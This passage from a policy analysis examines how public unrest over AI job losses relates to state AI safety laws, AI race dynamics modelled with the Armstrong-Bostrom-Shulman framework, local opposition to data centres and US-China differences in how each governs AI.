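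California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. The bill came mainly out of a debate among experts. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before and asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill backed by the state's union federation that would have restricted the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. If SB 53 had come mainly from anger over jobs, the unions' bill would probably have done better.

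New York and Illinois also dealt with jobs and safety separately. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covers safety frameworks and incident reports. The state had earlier begun asking employers who announced mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. Illinois already had a law against discrimination by AI in hiring when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

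The contents of these three laws suggest that job politics played a minor part, but they don't show why each legislator voted for them. A politician may support a safety law because voters are angry about AI in general, partly because of jobs. This is most plausible for Illinois, which acted when the backlash was strongest. The timing also shows that the attacks of April 2026 did not make safety legislation impossible. To measure the influence of job fears, researchers could check whether unions lobbied for the bills and whether legislators from districts with more workers exposed to AI were more likely to support them, controlling for party.

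The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the closest connection with job politics. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, and pause advanced AI development. Sanders had already campaigned on AI and jobs, and in October 2025 he published a Senate staff report with a warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, at their institute in Berkeley.

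Sanders's case could therefore be an example of job politics carrying safety ideas into Congress. Leicht, writing in the spring about an earlier bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, thought they would have turned against AI anyway, because opposing it fitted their long-standing case against large corporations. Safety advocates had reached them early and influenced what they said, but the bill was badly designed and had almost no chance of passing. The later Act has also done little to unite the two causes around a single demand. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would directly address one of safety researchers' main fears, but employers could still replace staff with existing models.

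## Whether unrest would speed up or slow down AI races

A safety law binds only the developers within a government's reach, and they may cut precautions if they fear that a rival will build a powerful system first. Unrest over lost jobs could speed up or slow down such a race, or make it more dangerous without changing its speed.

### Why a race erodes precaution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

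A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a lead *L*. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. It therefore compares two payoffs:

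accepting defeat = *s*(1 − *e*)

overtaking = *s* − *L*

The two are equal when *s* = *L*/*e*. If the leader were any safer than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting precautions and overtaking it. The leader therefore chooses

safety = lead ÷ hostility,

up to a maximum of 1. The table works through some invented values.

| Lead | Hostility | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
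| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 73 per cent |

More teams also make the race more dangerous in this version of the model. If each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1 and hostility is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Knowledge can also increase the danger. For two equally hostile teams, the chance of disaster is only 50 per cent if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own.

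In this simplified model, each team chooses its safety level once, the winner takes everything, and no government can impose rules. Real companies release one AI system after another, and some safety work makes their products more useful. The model is therefore better for showing which conditions raise the danger than for estimating its size.

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss unrest, so applying their model to it is only an illustration. If leaders responded to unrest by blaming a foreign rival, hostility might rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If protesters delayed data centres in the leading country, its lead might shrink from 0.3 to 0.2. Either change would raise the chance of disaster from 40 to 60 per cent. Unrest in the trailing country could instead widen the lead to 0.4, which would reduce the chance to 20 per cent.

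### Blaming a foreign rival

American politicians already defend data centres by pointing to competition with China. After New York paused construction of the largest ones in July 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the decision "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). But *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (Axios, 2026) doubts that voters care much about beating China.

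Political scientists have long asked whether leaders provoke conflict abroad to distract people from trouble at home. The usual example is Argentina, whose military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, three days after a large protest led by trade unions. In *The Limits of Diversion*, Taylor Fravel examined that invasion and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, two cases the theory should fit especially well. He found that disputes over territory and influence explained both invasions better than domestic unrest did.

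Studies of many countries also give mixed results. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins found more support for the theory among countries with a long-standing rival, a situation closer to that of the United States and China. However, Fravel's earlier research found that the Chinese government had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often when it faced threats at home and wanted its neighbours' cooperation.

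This research gives little reason to expect a government to start a war because AI has put people out of work. Speeding up an AI programme would be a much less drastic way to distract the public, but no study has tested whether leaders use technological competition for this purpose. The public might be receptive, since the experiments on blame found that people wanted protection from imports even when technology had caused the job losses.

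A more hostile government might also take control of AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares private development under light regulation with an American government project that seeks global dominance. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. Under the government project, it rates the risk of war as high rather than medium, but the risk of misuse as low rather than high, because the project would limit the spread of powerful models. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt, and the paper does not claim that unrest would lead to a government project.

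### Compensation, relocation and surveillance

A government that pays displaced workers out of AI profits has a reason to keep those profits growing. The American tobacco industry is a partial precedent. In 1998 it agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris in 2003 to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, attorneys general from many states asked for a smaller bond because they feared the company would go bankrupt and stop paying the states. A government that needed AI revenue for pensions or a basic income might resist a safety pause for similar reasons.

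The payments need not have this effect. A government that owned shares in AI companies could use its votes to demand more precautions, and a fund that invested in many industries would lose less from a pause. Nobody has tried such a scheme with AI on a large scale, so the tobacco case is only an analogy.

Opposition could also push developers towards places with weaker oversight. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that getting electricity quickly matters more to a data centre's returns than energy prices or tax breaks do. Long delays give developers a strong reason to look elsewhere, and Gulf states are offering energy and capital. There is more evidence of governments trying to attract developers than of protests driving them abroad.

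The effect on safety would depend on where the developers went. A law that regulates developers, such as California's SB 53, can still apply to a developer whose computers are in another state. Moving abroad would be riskier, because a foreign government might gain access to the models or make inspections difficult.

Unrest can also increase government demand for surveillance. The study of facial recognition in China found that local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and that the suppliers then developed more products. That is good evidence of faster development in one part of the industry, but facial recognition is very different from frontier AI. Governments would have a greater effect on the frontier race if they also paid for more capable models to read messages or identify organisers.

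### How much computing capacity opposition has delayed

Blocking data centres is the most direct way for the public to slow AI development. People who oppose data centres are often angry about AI in general. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), polling by the consulting firm Milltown Partners found that only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data centre. Job losses could therefore increase opposition to data centres even in places that have lost few jobs. Milltown advises leading AI companies, which may have an interest in how people interpret the result.

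The table gives several estimates of what local opposition has stopped.

| Source | Period in 2026 | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 projects, about $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 projects, $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | July to September | 16 projects, $64 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | About $130 billion | Cancelled |
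| Heatmap Pro | January to September | At least $260 billion | Cancelled |

The first-quarter figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's third-quarter estimate is twice that of Relae, another research firm. In *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), Heatmap considers even its own figure an undercount, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects Relae counted, through formal refusals or zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

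None of these figures measures lost computing power. A developer may propose several sites and build on only one, so a cancellation in one town may lead to construction in another. Many proposals would also have failed without any protest. Plans for data centres in Texas alone came to 474 gigawatts, according to the headline of an article quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Texas’ 474GW Data Centre Ramp up in Doubt* (2026), while the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the whole United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028.

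SemiAnalysis also checked which individual projects local bans would delay. By October 2026 there were more than 300 bans, covering areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres. SemiAnalysis found that only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to open late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That was about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027. The other bans did not cover the site, affected a different permit or came at the wrong time.

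That count excludes Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide data center pause in the summer of 2026. Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, reports that BloombergNEF analysts thought the pause could delay a fifth of the country's planned data center capacity. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, reports that Texas regulators took 35 permitting actions in the following weeks despite the pause.

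The largest delays may come later. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, calculated that about three-quarters of the data-centre capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction. Most of the capacity planned for 2028 was not, and they considered a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to it. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres then won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

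The power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If a developer's computing power grew at that rate, losing 6 per cent of it would set the developer back by roughly a month, and losing 20 per cent by roughly three months. These are upper estimates for delays to new sites, because the developer would keep the computers it already had.

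Shortages of power and equipment cause delays too. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 per cent of the data centres due to open in 2026 would be late (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). It attributed the delays to local opposition, limited electricity supplies and a shortage of grid equipment. SemiAnalysis disputes a similar claim that half of the year's capacity would be late or cancelled.

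### Dearer capital and limits on using AI

Opposition can slow development by making it more expensive to finance. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley said investors should price political backlash into a project "like land, power, or labor" (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX told potential shareholders that public hostility to AI could lead to restrictions on the technology.

Investors have shown little sign of reluctance so far. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) describes them as "raining money" on AI companies despite the protests. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded in August that a lack of funding was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power for frontier AI. Higher costs may matter more to smaller developers. If those developers dropped out, fewer teams would be racing, but the remaining ones would have more power.

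Limits on using AI at work would reduce the income that AI companies can spend on their next model. Cameron describes a scenario by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public scepticism slow adoption and keep the effects on jobs manageable. Slower adoption could reduce both unrest and investment in AI. But as with a pause on deployment, companies could still develop models and sell them abroad.

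### Whether a slowdown narrows the lead

In May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who describe the lead as fragile. If American capacity had been a fifth smaller and everyone else's had stayed the same, the American share would have been about 71 per cent instead of 75. DIGITIMES forecasts in *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) that the United States will keep a substantial lead over China until at least 2030. The delays measured so far are therefore unlikely to let China overtake the United States in computing capacity.

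Years of restrictions on American data centres might help China catch up in AI. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) argues that China's progress depends partly on American policy, and describes more uncertainty after the election in Texas. China is also constrained, especially by American export controls on advanced chips, and delaying a building permit in Texas does not give Chinese developers more of them.

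Protests could narrow America's lead over China without making American companies less careful. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, which may be another company in the same country. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, a Chinese company has 0.6, and hostility is 0.5. The leader's safety is its lead divided by hostility, 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. If protests set both American companies back by 0.2, the Chinese company gets closer but the leader's safety stays the same. If protests set them back by 0.35, the Chinese company moves into second place, 0.05 behind, and the leader's safety falls to 0.1.

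The leading American developers were one another's closest rivals in late 2026, so a modest nationwide slowdown would probably affect their caution less than warnings about China suggest. Delays that hit some companies harder than others could matter more, by narrowing or widening the gaps between them. The model also leaves out any direct benefit of a few months' delay, but safety researchers could use the time to test AI systems, and governments could use it to negotiate.

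### Jobs, order and speed in China and the United States

China protects some workers from replacement by AI while encouraging companies to use it. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of Liu, who collected map data by hand and was dismissed when the company switched to an AI system. The company relied on a rule that allows dismissal after a major change in circumstances. An arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business choice. Courts in Hangzhou also sided with an employee who had refused a lower-paid post after AI took over their job.

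Such rulings make replacing workers more expensive but do not prohibit automation. Compensation for unlawful dismissal in China is normally two months' pay for each year of service, twice the usual severance. The rulings guide other tribunals without strictly binding them. They also do not protect graduates whom a company decides not to hire. Youth unemployment is a sensitive subject in China. After the rate reached a record 21.3 per cent in June 2023, the government stopped publishing it for several months and then introduced a new measure that excluded students.

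Speed remains a priority for the Chinese government, whose "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Under the same plan, officials are to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, contrasts China's central planning of data centres with the local disputes that delay American ones.

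In the United States, employers can legally dismiss most workers for almost any reason, including to replace them with AI. The federal government's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, promised retraining and research into AI's effects on work, but no general protection against replacement. Americans who object to being replaced have more influence over local building permits and elections than over their employers' decisions.

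| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer dismiss staff to replace them with AI? | Tribunals have ruled against it | Usually yes |
| How does the government respond to public anger? | Censorship, policing and selective concessions | Elections, courts and new laws, with policing of violence |
| What would public pressure be likeliest to slow? | Layoffs and some uses of AI | Data centres, and possibly adoption |
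| Who pushes for faster AI? | Central and local government | Companies and the federal government |

If unrest grew equally in the United States and China, it would probably delay more data centres in the United States, because local opponents there have more ways to stop them. The Chinese government could restrict the use of AI at work faster than the US government if layoffs threatened public order. This comparison is a judgement about institutions, and neither country has had a large wave of AI layoffs to test it.

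### Political stability as a competitive advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats political stability as part of a country's strength in AI competition. It argues that AI could displace workers much faster than the Industrial Revolution did. Retraining might be too slow, and welfare systems could struggle because governments designed them for temporary unemployment or for losses in one industry at a time. Who benefits would depend on whether some scarce human skills remain essential. If none do, the owners of computing power could take most of the profits.

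One proposal is to tax AI services and return some of the money to the public. Its proponents warn that a later government could stop the payments, so they propose giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. Citizens could then withhold computing power, much as workers can now withhold labour.

The proposal is meant to preserve the bargaining power that workers may lose, but it has the same weakness as other promises. A government that controls the data centres could cancel the keys or build new computers that don't need them. Millions of people would also have to refuse together to have much effect, and those with no other income might be the least able to hold out.

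Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state seeking to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or even physical attacks on data centres. They think this threat could discourage reckless races if governments communicate clearly. They recommend building AI facilities far from cities, which might also reduce local opposition. Barnett and Scher, however, rate the risk of war under such mutual threats as high.

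Domestic political violence could make mutual threats of sabotage harder to manage, although *Superintelligence Strategy* does not discuss this possibility. If militants cut the power to a large data centre, as anarchists cut power cables in Berlin in January 2026, a government might at first suspect a foreign state. Mistaken retaliation would be more likely during a crisis, when officials would have little time to investigate and would already expect an attack.
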